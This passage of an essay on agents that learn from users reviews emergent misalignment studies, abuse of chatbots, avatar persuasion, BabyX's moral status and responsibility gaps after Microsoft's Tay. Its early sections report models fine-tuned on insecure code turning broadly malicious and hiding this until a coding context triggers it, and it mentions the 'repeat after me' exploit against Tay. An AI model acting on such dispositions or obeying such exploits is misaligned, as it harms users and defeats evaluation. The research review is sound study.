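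These results count against Yudkowsky's claim that programmers would have to write a hostile response into a machine. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the bad boy persona, but training on a few thousand wrong answers about cars or health was enough to bring out something like it. The results do not confirm that a machine would rebel like a mistreated teenager, because nobody had mistreated the model. But they make Yudkowsky's more general warning more plausible, because the model's dispositions determined what it learned from its training, and they were not those of a normal child. The model went from wrong answers about cars to recommending bank robbery, which a teenager taught the wrong way to change a tyre would not usually do.

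### How common is the effect?

Early reports made emergent misalignment look more common than it is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that Betley and colleagues got their headline rate of 20% from eight questions they had chosen because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 openly available models on about 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained other copies on secure code for comparison. They then gave each model 240 sentences to complete, including one that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

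GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the 12 open models, only two showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two consistent models had 235 and 671 billion weights, and across all 13 models the effect tended to be stronger in larger ones (a correlation of 0.67). Small models aren't necessarily safe, though. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* lists a model with 32 billion weights among those in which the original effect was strongest, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite other work that found a high rate in a model of that size after training on bad medical advice.

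The misbehaviour also came late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps and was still as well behaved as the copy trained on secure code, but it got worse after that. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard the problem as an avoidable result of too much training. However, an agent that learns from its users every day has no obvious point at which to stop training.

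### Do good lessons spread too?

There is less evidence that a narrow good lesson improves behaviour in general. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples could suppress the misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code, and some of the repair data they tried had nothing to do with ethics. This is encouraging, but the model had behaved well before the bad training, so the examples restored old behaviour, which is easier than creating it.

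The repair may also be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The models seemed fine on standard questions, whatever the proportions. But when their instructions mentioned coding, models trained on a higher proportion of insecure code gave more malicious answers. The result held for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. An agent that learned from kind people at home and cruel ones online might likewise pass every test at home and still behave cruelly online.

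In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained a language model on explicitly moral rewards. The model played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. One reward penalised the model for betraying a partner who had just cooperated. Another counted both players' winnings.

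A made-up example shows why this can work. Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the traitor gets 4 and the victim gets 0. A player rewarded only for its own points gains 1 by betraying, whatever the other does. If the reward is instead the sum of both players' points, cooperating is better in both cases, earning 6 instead of 4 with a cooperative partner and 4 instead of 2 with a traitor.

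Tennant and colleagues found that training on moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. The model therefore learned more than a trick for one game, but only slightly more, because the other games were similar. The training also wasn't much like an upbringing, because the researchers decided what was good and wrote it into the reward, which is close to what Yudkowsky recommended. Parents don't follow a formula when they praise a child, and their praise may depend on how tired they are.

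### From text models to embodied learners

All of these experiments used text models, so how far their results apply to an embodied agent depends on how the agent is built. If a language model supplies an avatar's words and the company retrains that model on users' conversations, learning one narrow kind of bad behavior could make the avatar's speech worse in other ways. None of the experiments examined whether a separate motion model would also start producing contemptuous facial expressions.

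BabyX and Novamente's dogs, by contrast, had not learned a range of human characters before their lessons began, so their teachers could not bring out a bad character by scolding them or a good one by praising them. Yudkowsky's original objection still applies to such agents almost unchanged. BabyX does have built-in emotions, but they are very different from whatever makes a child feel guilty.

At one lesson a minute, 6,000 examples would take 100 hours, which a family could spend with a household robot in a few months. The 200 examples that repaired a model would take less than three and a half hours. Unlike the researchers, however, families don't give thousands of consistently bad lessons on one subject. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to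 begin with. An ordinary household, with its mixture of good and bad examples, is probably less dangerous than the laboratory results suggest.

Memory might also make an agent misaligned, without any retraining. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Afonin and colleagues in which models read bad examples before answering. After examples of bad medical or security advice, 2% to 17% of their answers to other questions were misaligned, but examples of insecure code had no such effect. A companion that keeps notes of its owner's worst advice might be affected similarly, though notes about a person differ from a series of worked examples.

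The models trained on mixed data showed what they had learned only when the context triggered it, so tests of robots from different households should include situations that resemble those in which a family behaved badly.

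## What difference do a face and a body make?

Most of the evidence so far comes from programs without a face, such as Tay, ChatGPT and the text models that researchers retrained on bad advice. A face or body could matter in three ways. People might treat an embodied agent differently, and so teach it different things. The agent might have more influence over them. They might also owe it something that they do not owe a text chatbot. The evidence on how people treat embodied agents is indirect, but a recent experiment somewhat supports the idea that these agents are more persuasive. What people owe an agent seems to depend mostly on what happens inside it.

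### What users said to Jabberwacky

Antonella De Angeli, then at the University of Manchester, studied how people talk to conversational agents outside the laboratory. In *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, she and Carpenter examined conversations with Jabberwacky, a chatbot that went online in 1997, eleven years before Cleverbot. Jabberwacky conversed only in writing and, like Cleverbot, stored what users typed and drew on it for later replies.

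They selected 146 conversations from the logs for 22 November 2004, including all 103 in which the user had typed more than 20 messages. Ten were mainly in languages other than English. Of the other 136, 14 were mostly about hard-core sex. Jabberwacky contributed little to these, because Carpenter had filtered out most obscene material, but the users kept going for ten turns on average.

De Angeli and Carpenter also listed the 147 nouns, verbs and adjectives that users typed most often, and found that about 10% of them were insulting or obscene. Times Higher Education reported this as 10% of all the words used, which is a much bigger claim. The F-word occurred 70 times that day, "love" 86 times and "you" 1,751 times.

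One user called Jabberwacky a slave and ordered it to give its name. Users also called it a liar 22 times, usually because it had contradicted itself. A program that answers with material from many different people can't easily avoid contradictions, so the way Jabberwacky learned probably provoked some of the abuse.

De Angeli and Carpenter suggest that users saw themselves as the master and the chatbot as the slave, and insulted it to mark the difference between humans and machines. This explanation fits the conversation about the slave, but we can't tell from the logs why most people were rude. Some may have been testing the program, and others may have been just as rude to strangers online. De Angeli also told Times Higher Education that some users treated the bot with respect and compassion, as if it were a new friend.

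One day's traffic on one website is enough to show that people will abuse an agent that has no body, though the sample is small and over-represents long conversations.

### Gender and appearance

Giving an agent a body may change the kind of abuse it receives. In *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, De Angeli (2009) reviewed several studies and concluded that verbal abuse was common whatever form the agent took, but that sexual harassment seemed frequent whenever the agent had a female body.

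Brahnam and De Angeli, in *Gender affordances of conversational agents*, compiled a dictionary of sexual slang and derogatory terms and counted how often the terms appeared in the logs of different chatbots. Chatbots that presented as female received more swear words and more sexual attention than those that presented as male. One of the female bots, Kathy, also got more comments on its looks than a bot with a male avatar did. A bot's gender affected how people spoke to it more than the topics they chose.

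An agent that learns from its users could turn this difference in treatment into a difference in behaviour. Suppose a company gives the same learning program a male avatar in one app and a female avatar in another, and each version stores what its users type. The female version will probably receive more sexual remarks and insults, and it may repeat them to later users. The two agents would then behave differently, even though the company wrote the same code for both.

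A program doesn't need a face to have a gender. Luda was a text chatbot with the persona of a young woman, and Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) note in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* that users often assign a gender even to ChatGPT. A visible body mainly makes gender harder to avoid. People classified an agent as male when researchers gave it a man's hat and as female when they gave it pink earmuffs.

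Even a chatbot without a body may also attract abuse by seeming human. Keijsers, Eyssel and Bartneck (2021) analysed 283 conversations with Cleverbot and found more verbal aggression and more sexual comments when the bot appeared more humanlike. Cleverbot's replies could have provoked the aggression, but the aggression could also have made the replies seem more human. Cleverbot answers an insult with something that a person once typed in response to a similar insult, and an angry human retort may sound more human than small talk.

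These findings don't fit the simple idea that people treat talking computers as they treat one another. In *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) thought that users treat the computers more like something "not quite an object yet not quite human".

No researchers seem to have given a learning agent a face for half of its users, left it as text for the rest, and compared what the two groups taught it. Even a small effect could be important. In the earlier example of a bot that stores replies, the 1% of users who were hostile supplied about 34% of the store. If a face raised the proportion of hostile users to 2%, they would supply about 51%. But a face might equally make people kinder. The users who feared they had hurt the feelings of Soul Machines' characters, for example, would be unlikely to teach them insults.

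### Do avatars persuade people more than text does?

Researchers studying persuasion have compared embodied and text-only agents more directly. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 people in the United States to six groups of 94 to 100. Four groups each discussed sustainable consumption aloud with a different avatar: a beluga whale, a simulated Greta Thunberg, a simulated Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group used a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. All five agents had the same facts about packaging, and the conversations lasted at least five minutes.

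Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two equally priced products in each of four categories: snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit. One product in each pair had less packaging, and the score was the number of times, from zero to four, that a participant chose it.

| Group | Average rise in score | Difference from no conversation, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | 0.49 |
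| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | 0.61 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| No conversation | 0.57 | – |

The adjusted figures account for people's starting scores and characteristics. Even people who had talked to neither the chatbot nor an avatar chose more sustainably the second time, perhaps because they had worked out what the task was about. All four avatars led to a measurable further improvement, but the text chatbot did not.

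The fairest test of embodiment compares the unnamed woman avatar with the text chatbot, because neither had a famous identity or a special persuasive strategy. Participants with the avatar made an average of 0.40 more sustainable choices out of four, or about one extra in every ten choices. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 0.67, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance but could be quite small.

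It is less certain that the woman's face caused the effect. The avatar group saw a picture, heard a voice and spoke aloud, while the chatbot group did none of these things. People usually speak faster than they type, so five minutes of speech may also have contained more persuasion. A voice assistant with no face might have done just as well. The images were also static, so the avatars lacked the nods, glances and gestures that Cassell used to define an embodied conversational agent.

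The effect was also narrow. No group became more willing than the control group to donate to a climate cause or share climate information, and none changed its views on climate policy. Only those who talked to the whale ended up with greener general attitudes, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The product choices cost participants nothing, and nobody received the products.

About two months later, 287 participants returned and did the task again. The whale group still chose more sustainably than the group that had talked to nobody, by 0.66 choices. The estimates for the other three avatars were also positive, at 0.26 to 0.45, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The whale did not clearly outperform the other avatars in a direct comparison, so the results don't show that whales persuade for longer than people do. Some participants had also talked to their agent again in the meantime,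 so the results don't show how long the effect of a single conversation lasts.

Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn mention a virtual reality experiment in which a body made an agent feel more present but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks. In another experiment, text, voice and avatar versions of a simulated future self had similar effects. De Angeli cites a 2007 meta-analysis that found no support for the "persona effect", the claim that a lifelike character makes people feel more positive and work more productively. The new result is therefore good evidence that a talking avatar can be more persuasive than text, but not that it usually will be.

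If an avatar does have this advantage, the advantage applies whatever the agent has learned to say. In the earlier example, a companion learned to flatter a man about opening a bar. It might be more likely to get him to resign if it spoke aloud and had a friendly face.

### Human-like design without a body

Ethicists often discuss influence as part of the broader topic of human-like design. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* found 22 studies on the ethics of making such systems seem human, 17 of them from 2025. Even without a body, a chatbot that writes "I understand" or "I feel" gives people a reason to see it as human.

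The review groups the risks by what users come to believe about the agent. Some think it is an expert and rely on bad advice. Others think it cares about them, and tell it more than they should or put off seeking help from a person. Others give it a social role, such as friend or partner, and expect loyalty it cannot give.

The studies connect these mistakes to five ethical concerns: autonomy, dignity, fairness, privacy, and who has a duty of care. A character's default design can be unfair if it repeats gender stereotypes or disadvantages neurodivergent users. Privacy is a particular problem with agents that learn from interaction, because whatever a user confides may go into the agent's memory or its next round of training.

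Some of the studies defend human-like design because it may comfort people, make them more open to care, and support them when no professional is available. The review neither endorses nor rejects it. Whether a design is acceptable depends on the setting, on which human qualities it suggests, and on whether users know they are taking part in make-believe. A simulated therapist that seems to care about a suicidal teenager therefore needs a stronger justification than a cartoon museum guide that seems enthusiastic about dinosaurs.

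Only six of the 22 studies in the review reported empirical research, so it mostly covers arguments. The review also cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which found that human-like cues in text-based agents had a small positive effect on how users responded. This is further evidence that a program can have some social influence through words alone.

### Is it wrong to abuse an agent?

De Angeli describes a 2008 debate about whether abusing a human-like machine is wrong. Whitby wanted professional bodies for computing to deal with the question urgently, partly because violence towards something that looks human might make people less sensitive to real violence. Dix argued that if looking after an artificial pet can teach a child to care, an agent that invites cruelty can do moral damage too. Thimbleby thought this was sentimental. He pointed out that other abuses of technology, such as polluting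 the environment, do far more harm, and that engineers learn useful things from robots that fight each other.

De Angeli thought abusing agents mattered ethically only if it might eventually harm the user. She also worried about stereotypes, because people who get used to insulting obedient female characters might treat women worse. This is plausible, but there is no hard evidence for it.

### Mistreating BabyX

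BabyX, a simulated 18-month-old, is a harder case because it looks and acts like a baby and its emotions come from a model of the brain. Its developers asked in 2021 what would be wrong with being cruel to it.

The developers were concerned with deliberate, unjustified meanness to BabyX, not with everything that upsets it. Real babies get frustrated when they fail at something, and parents sometimes have to speak sharply to them. Psychologists also upset babies slightly in approved experiments, for example by having a parent look at the baby briefly without reacting. An occasional cross word is part of a baby's normal life, but the developers thought that constant cross words would probably be mistreatment.

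Even if the simulated infant BabyX feels nothing, a user who is repeatedly cruel to it might get into the habit and treat real babies worse. The closest evidence comes from research on violent video games, and it is contradictory. Some large meta-analyses find that violent games make players more aggressive, and others find almost no effect. A few studies suggest that the effect is stronger when the graphics are realistic or the player is more immersed. BabyX is very realistic, and the user faces it from about where a parent would be.

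Good effects are possible too. Parents-to-be could practise with BabyX, and medical students could use it to learn how to treat a baby in pain before treating a real one. Some have even suggested that people inclined to hurt others could hurt an avatar instead, but BabyX's developers ruled out offering it for that purpose. They also worried that someone who had recently lost a baby might become attached to a simulation that could not return the feeling.

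The developers decided that for now the risks mostly outweighed the benefits, and kept BabyX from the general public. This was a reasonable precaution, but it rested on an analogy with video games. They had no evidence that anyone had treated a child worse after being cruel to BabyX. They also found it hard to argue that cruelty to BabyX would be wrong in itself if it affected no one.

### Judging an agent by its behaviour

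If BabyX could suffer, cruelty to it would be wrong regardless of how the cruelty affected the user. The philosopher John Danaher argues that if a robot behaves in roughly the same way as a being that has moral status, we should give the robot the same status. He calls this view ethical behaviourism. Under it, a robot that behaved like a dog would deserve the consideration we give a dog.

Danaher accepts that people and animals probably have moral status because they can feel. He treats behaviour as evidence of suffering, not as what makes suffering matter. Nobody can observe another person's pain directly. When someone touches a hot stove, winces, cries out and avoids the stove the next day, we conclude that it hurt. If this is enough evidence for a person or a dog, Danaher sees no good reason to demand more from a robot.

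He accepts that brain activity could in principle count as evidence, but thinks we know too little about how brains produce feelings to rely on it. This caution is sensible because people have often found reasons to discount the suffering of those unlike them, and a rule based on behaviour makes that harder.

BabyX's developers replied with an example from their own company, the Level 2 Digital Person. This scripted character, described at the start, can convince users that it has feelings. The developers argued that on Danaher's view it probably deserves a small amount of moral consideration, but they thought almost everyone would agree that it deserves none.

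Jilles Smids, another critic of Danaher, argued that the best explanation for a robot's emotional behaviour is usually that its designers wanted it to behave that way. But this argument would count against BabyX too, since its designers also wanted it to cry and smile. The developers therefore compared how the two characters produce their emotions.

| | BabyX | Level 2 Digital Person |
|---|---|---|
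| The body's role in emotion | Simulated senses and chemicals help produce it | The body only displays it |
| Internal state | Changes continuously in many respects | Moves between contexts that an author wrote |
| Goals | Interact with its emotions | None |
| Learning | Links new things to emotions | None |
| Its own emotions | Can identify and report them | Has no means of doing so |

They concluded that BabyX is closer than the Digital Person to being a moral patient, a being that can be wronged and whose interests count for their own sake.

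Danaher could reasonably reply that most of the differences in the table would show up in behaviour if someone watched for long enough. A user could shout at both characters whenever a toy appeared, then come back the next day and show them the toy in silence. BabyX might be upset by the toy, but the Digital Person would react as it always had. A judge could notice this without reading the code or having any technical training. The Digital Person example therefore shows that a few minutes of convincing behaviour are not enough, which Danaher could accept.

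The developers' method also depends on knowing which mechanisms matter. They followed the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who thought a mental state such as pain is defined by what it does. On this view, an agent can be in pain if it has sensors that detect certain events, some way of treating those events as bad, and behaviour that responds to them. They also drew on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who traces feelings to old circuits deep in the brain and points out that damage to these circuits can destroy consciousness. This suggests that people need the circuits to feel, but it does not show that a simplified computer model of them would feel anything.

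The developers thought it safe to assume that BabyX is not yet a moral patient, because its simulated brain is too simple. They thought it might one day deserve as much consideration as a rat or a mouse, and proposed that an ethics committee review its status periodically. Wrongly treating it as a moral patient would also do harm, for instance by preventing useful research.

They think learning is one of the features that bring BabyX closer to moral status. If they are right, an agent's ability to learn both lets a bad teacher spoil it and makes it more likely that the teacher is wronging it.

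### What would remain without the face?

If a company removed the face and voice from a companion app, most of the problems described in earlier sections would remain. The program could still store insults, learn to flatter people who reward it, and save one person's grievances as facts. Users could still confide in it too much or take it for a friend. If it kept a woman's name, some of them would probably still harass it.

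A company that replaced an embodied agent with a text-only one would lose whatever persuasive advantage the voice and face gave it, though nobody knows how much of this it could keep with the voice alone. It would also lose some ways of influencing people that text cannot match. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a 2005 experiment in which virtual agents became more persuasive by copying people's gestures, without the people noticing. An embodied agent that learned from approval might learn to do this on its own, and its makers would not find out by reading transcripts.

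An agent with a camera could also learn from its users' expressions. People can decide not to press a thumbs-up button, but they have much less control over their faces.

The face itself makes little difference to the argument about moral status. BabyX's developers think the Digital Person deserves no moral consideration, even though it has a realistic face. They focus instead on how BabyX's simulated body helps to produce its emotions, and a program that nobody ever saw could also have such a body. On Danaher's view, a visible body gives people more behaviour to judge, but a text chatbot could in principle qualify for moral status without one.

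## Who is responsible for what a learning agent becomes?

When Tay began posting abuse, some people blamed Microsoft and others blamed the users who had goaded it. Both groups assumed that somebody was at fault, but Matthias had argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a machine that keeps learning after its release can do harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Philosophers have since answered much of his argument. Lawmakers have been slower, and many of the rules that now apply to conversational agents concern privacy, disclosure or children and have little to do with learning.

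### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, of the University of Kassel, started with ordinary objects. If someone burns a candle in the normal way and sets the house on fire, that person is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it. Responsibility depends on control, and an operating manual gives the operator control by describing how the machine will behave.

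For learning machines, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an event only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules of behaviour, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
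3. People who cannot predict what a machine will do do not have enough control over it.
4. Learning machines will therefore cause some harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

He thought that giving up such machines was not a realistic solution, because people want them to do some work that no fixed program could do.

One of Matthias's examples is a physical robot, Sony's robot dog AIBO. Researchers had got it to learn words and to find better ways of walking across deep carpets. Matthias imagined a more advanced version that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, then gallops through the flat and injures a small child. Sony did not program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

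He supported the second premise by describing how programmers gradually lose control. A programmer who writes an ordinary program line by line can find and correct a faulty line, but one who trains a neural network can only test it. If the network uses reinforcement learning, even the test results go out of date, because the network keeps changing. The machine also learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it works. A lift that learns to wait at the 34th floor during a week-long conference will make some mistakes when the conference ends. Users and surroundings gain influence over the machine as its maker loses it.

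Matthias dismissed statistics as an answer because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But if a company's conversational agent sends a million replies a day and one in 10,000 is abusive, the company can expect about 100 abusive replies a day, even though it cannot predict which replies they will be. That is enough to judge whether the company should have released the agent. Matthias conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings.

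### Responsibility without control

The first premise is also open to doubt. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car, but most people would still hold the driver responsible for choosing to drive despite knowing a seizure was possible. They compare this case to that of an army officer who gives a child soldier a weapon. If the child kills civilians, we blame the officer, even though the officer could not control what the child did.

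On their account, people are responsible for a harm if they helped to cause it, decided freely, and knew or should have known that something like it could happen, even if they didn't know when or how. Sony could not have foreseen the gallop, but anyone who sells a robot that moves around a home and changes its own gait should expect that it may run into a child.

A defender of Matthias could reply that the driver did have control when getting into the car. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) bases a solution on this kind of control. It argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon could have left it off, and so had the control that blame requires. If that is right, the two sides agree about the driver and differ mainly over what to call control. But the power to switch something on cannot be enough for blame. The parents could have left the robot dog off too, and they would not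 be to blame if its battery exploded. Whether they are to blame for the gallop depends on what they knew about its learning.

Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a responsibility gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. For conversational agents, this gap has narrowed. Ten years after Tay, a company that lets the public teach an agent can hardly claim that it didn't expect the agent to repeat slurs. Before 2025, a company could more plausibly have claimed not to know that training a model on bad advice about cars could lead it to recommend bank robbery. Researchers have since published this effect, so that excuse no longer holds either.

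Another difficulty is that many people contribute to the result. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates Matthias's problem for current AI agents. Users, developers and the companies that deploy an agent all lack complete control over it, so it is hard to blame any one of them. But several people can share the blame for a harm. Lauwaert and Oimann cite the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. It was difficult to determine each person's share of the responsibility, but everyone would agree that someone was responsible.

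The agent itself cannot take the blame. Punishment and reproach make sense only for someone they can affect, and Lauwaert and Oimann think they can't affect current machines. Even the ability to feel pain might not be enough to make an agent responsible, since dogs feel pain and we don't hold them responsible for knocking over a vase.

### What else can go missing

Blame is only part of what people want after something goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described one gap among four:

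- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability.** The people who make or use a system cannot explain to others why it acted as it did.
- **Public accountability.** Citizens cannot get an explanation of a decision by a public body that relied on the system.
- **Active responsibility.** The people involved are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm beforehand.

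Peter Lee accepted full responsibility for Tay on Microsoft's behalf, so there was no obvious gap in culpability. But the company never explained how the bot chose its replies, which left a gap in accountability. A company can therefore accept the blame and still leave others unable to learn from what happened. Zoe Quinn complained that Tay's makers had not asked how people could use it to hurt someone, which is a concern about active responsibility.

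Some philosophers, including Simpson and Müller, think the gap in culpability does not matter much. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe their view, bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this if builders keep the risk as low as is technically feasible. The reply is that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for a learning machine. If engineers set the standard alone, they may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect, and the public may disagree.

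A company can also take responsibility for something without being to blame for it. In *Moral entanglement*, Goetze (2021) distinguishes accepting fault, taking on obligations and carrying them out. In *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022), he argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even if they are not to blame for the harm those systems cause. On this view, Sony could owe the injured child's family help and an explanation, and other owners a corrected gait, whether or not it could have foreseen the gallop. This would meet most of the family's practical needs, though it would not satisfy someone who wants a culprit.

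### Why ignorance is no excuse

The computer ethicists Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, accept Matthias's second premise, that developers cannot know how learning software will behave, but draw the opposite conclusion from it. They define learning software as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. They see its unpredictability as a reason to keep it away from the public until it is safer. They adapt an old legal maxim and hold that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse".

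In 2008, eight years before Tay, Wolf and colleagues wrote that designers, buyers, trainers and anyone who puts an artificial agent to use share a duty to avoid harm, and that not knowing what the agent will do is itself an ethical lapse. Lee said that Microsoft had overlooked one specific attack on Tay. Wolf and colleagues reply that learning software always has some such weakness. Even if Microsoft could not have foreseen this attack, they argue, it should have expected Tay to do something unforeseen and guarded against that before the release. Switching Tay off afterwards was only a reaction, perhaps more to the outcry than to the tweets.

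The argument works because it concerns Microsoft's decision to release Tay. Microsoft fully controlled whether and when Tay went online, even though it did not control each tweet.

Wolf and colleagues would allow a limited release after thorough tests in a controlled setting, with warnings to the public about what might go wrong. Taken literally, the maxim would forbid any release, even a limited one, since no amount of testing removes all ignorance. Wolf and colleagues do not say how much ignorance is acceptable, which is the difficult question.

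Tay is also a weaker example than they suppose. If its repeat command was a written rule, ordinary testing should have found it. That would make Microsoft more clearly at fault, but it would do little to show that learning software needs special precautions. Zo's remark about the Quran would have been a better example.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also thought Microsoft should have known better, because other developers were already working to a higher standard. But in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson (2016) gave the company credit for taking responsibility for its mistake. She contrasted Microsoft with Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots, who had told a symposium that anyone who held him responsible for his bots did not understand agency. In her view, few of the things that can act are moral agents, and we can't sensibly blame a bot just because it posted an insult by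 itself.

### Four demands on developers

Wolf and colleagues make four demands of anyone whose software learns directly from the public.

Microsoft should have had Tay learn in a controlled setting, using volunteers, regulating what they could say, and changing one condition at a time to see how the bot responded. Wolf and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Luciano Floridi the idea of an environment that combines people's good actions and isolates their bad ones. They offer Candid as an example to follow. It was a social media platform whose software learned to score posts as positive or negative and held back the worst. Since the software published nothing of its own, a mistake affected only one person, who could rephrase the post or, if the company allowed it, appeal. Candid was safer than Tay, but it avoided the problem by not talking, which would defeat the purpose of a companion.

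**Law and review boards.** Universities in the United States need approval to experiment on people from an institutional review board, a committee that protects the participants. Wolf and colleagues think such a board would probably have objected to Tay, and they want something similar for all learning software that meets the public. They compare Tay to a fatal crash involving Tesla's autopilot, although the autopilot was not learning software. The driver who died had chosen to use the autopilot, but the driver of the lorry his car hit had not agreed to its use, just as Zoe Quinn had not volunteered for Microsoft's experiment.

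A review board would need the makers to disclose every detail of the system and, above all, what they do not understand about it. Microsoft did roughly the opposite with Tay when it called the technology its "special sauce."

Wolf and colleagues ask for more tests, more filters and a longer wait before the software affects anyone outside the company. They also think staff should have monitored Tay closely during its first day, so that no offensive tweet appeared and its attackers could not tell whether they had succeeded. Tay posted nearly a hundred tweets a minute, so at five seconds per tweet, this would have taken about eight people reading without a break. Microsoft could have afforded that for a day, or it could have slowed the bot down. A companion service with millions of private conversations would find either harder, and its users would object to staff reading what they wrote.

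Wolf and colleagues also objected to the way Microsoft presented Tay. Every tweet carried a picture of a young woman, but users had to make an effort to find the label identifying the account as a bot. They consider this an implicit deception and think developers should have to justify such deception case by case. If they are right, the makers of lifelike avatars have much to justify, because users usually see the face for much longer than the label.

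### The case for boring agents

In 2011 the same three ethicists wrote that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". They thought that, because of their duty to the public, developers should almost always restrict self-modifying code and limit the use of neural networks. They did not think the possible gains from more adaptable and human-like agents justified the enormous risks.

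Matthias had already given reasons to use machines that learn. Traffic in a tall building changes constantly, so a lift with a fixed program would serve it badly. His other examples were a vehicle exploring Mars and a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. In such places, a mistaken diagnosis may be better than none.

For a conversational agent, the gains from learning are smaller but real. Suppose a fixed agent misunderstands five messages in a hundred, while a learning agent misunderstands only three but sends one abusive reply in 10,000. Over a million messages, learning prevents 20,000 misunderstandings and causes 100 abusive replies. An elderly man whose companion agent finally understands his accent might gladly accept this, but a museum that uses an avatar to greet school parties might not. These totals also don't show who is affected, and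 the people who benefit are not always the people who receive the abuse.

The preference for boring agents is most convincing when strangers' messages can change what an agent says to everyone, immediately and without review. It is least convincing for personal memory. A companion that forgets every evening that its user's wife has died is predictable but cruel, and remembering her death does not affect anyone else.

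Ruling out learning would no longer produce the predictability that Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky wanted. Unlike Soul Machines' scripted Digital Person, a large language model is unpredictable even if its weights never change again, because nobody can list in advance what it will say. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky's limits on neural networks would also exclude nearly every conversational agent now in use.

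### The users' share

The public's reactions to Tay did little to help divide the blame. In the tweets that Neff and Nagy studied, one person cited the proverb that it takes a village to raise a child, and others accused millennials of ruining the bot, although Microsoft had designed it to talk like a millennial. Neff and Nagy thought it inadequate to blame either human nature or runaway technology. They also saw in Lee's apology, and criticised, the assumption that a technology is sound as long as people use it as its designers intended.

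"Talking to Bots: Symbiotic Agency and the Case of Tay" proposes the term "symbiotic agency" for the way Tay's behaviour came jointly from its code, its designers' intentions, and users' ideas about what such a bot was for. This describes well how the tweets came about, but it does not settle who did wrong. For that, we need to know what each person understood and could have done differently.

Someone who typed "repeat after me" to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, followed by a white supremacist slogan, knew what would happen and deserves blame for the tweet. That does not necessarily reduce Microsoft's blame, because blame is not a fixed amount to share out. A bank that leaves its vault open has failed its customers, even though the thief is a criminal. Neff and Nagy quote a critic, Sinders, who called it a design flaw if people can teach a bot to be racist, particularly on a network with a long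 history of harassment.

Most people who teach an agent are in a different position. The women whose private messages became Luda's replies did not know that Luda existed. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may not know that the rating affects anyone else, and that rating may be one of millions. Such users are not responsible on Lauwaert and Oimann's account, because they neither knew nor should have known about this effect. A clear notice would make them a little more responsible, but one rating would still have almost no effect.

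Users can bear more of the responsibility when a companion remembers what they tell it. If a man spends months telling his companion to sneer at foreigners and then has it greet his guests, he is responsible for any insult much as if he had recorded it himself. The company may also be at fault for making it so easy to teach the companion this behavior.

A practical reason to put most of the duty on developers is that they can prevent some harms more easily than anyone can stop the users who cause them. The people who attacked Tay were numerous and mostly anonymous, and others would have replaced any who stopped, but Microsoft could have prevented the tweets they dictated by removing one command.

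### Is a developer like a parent?

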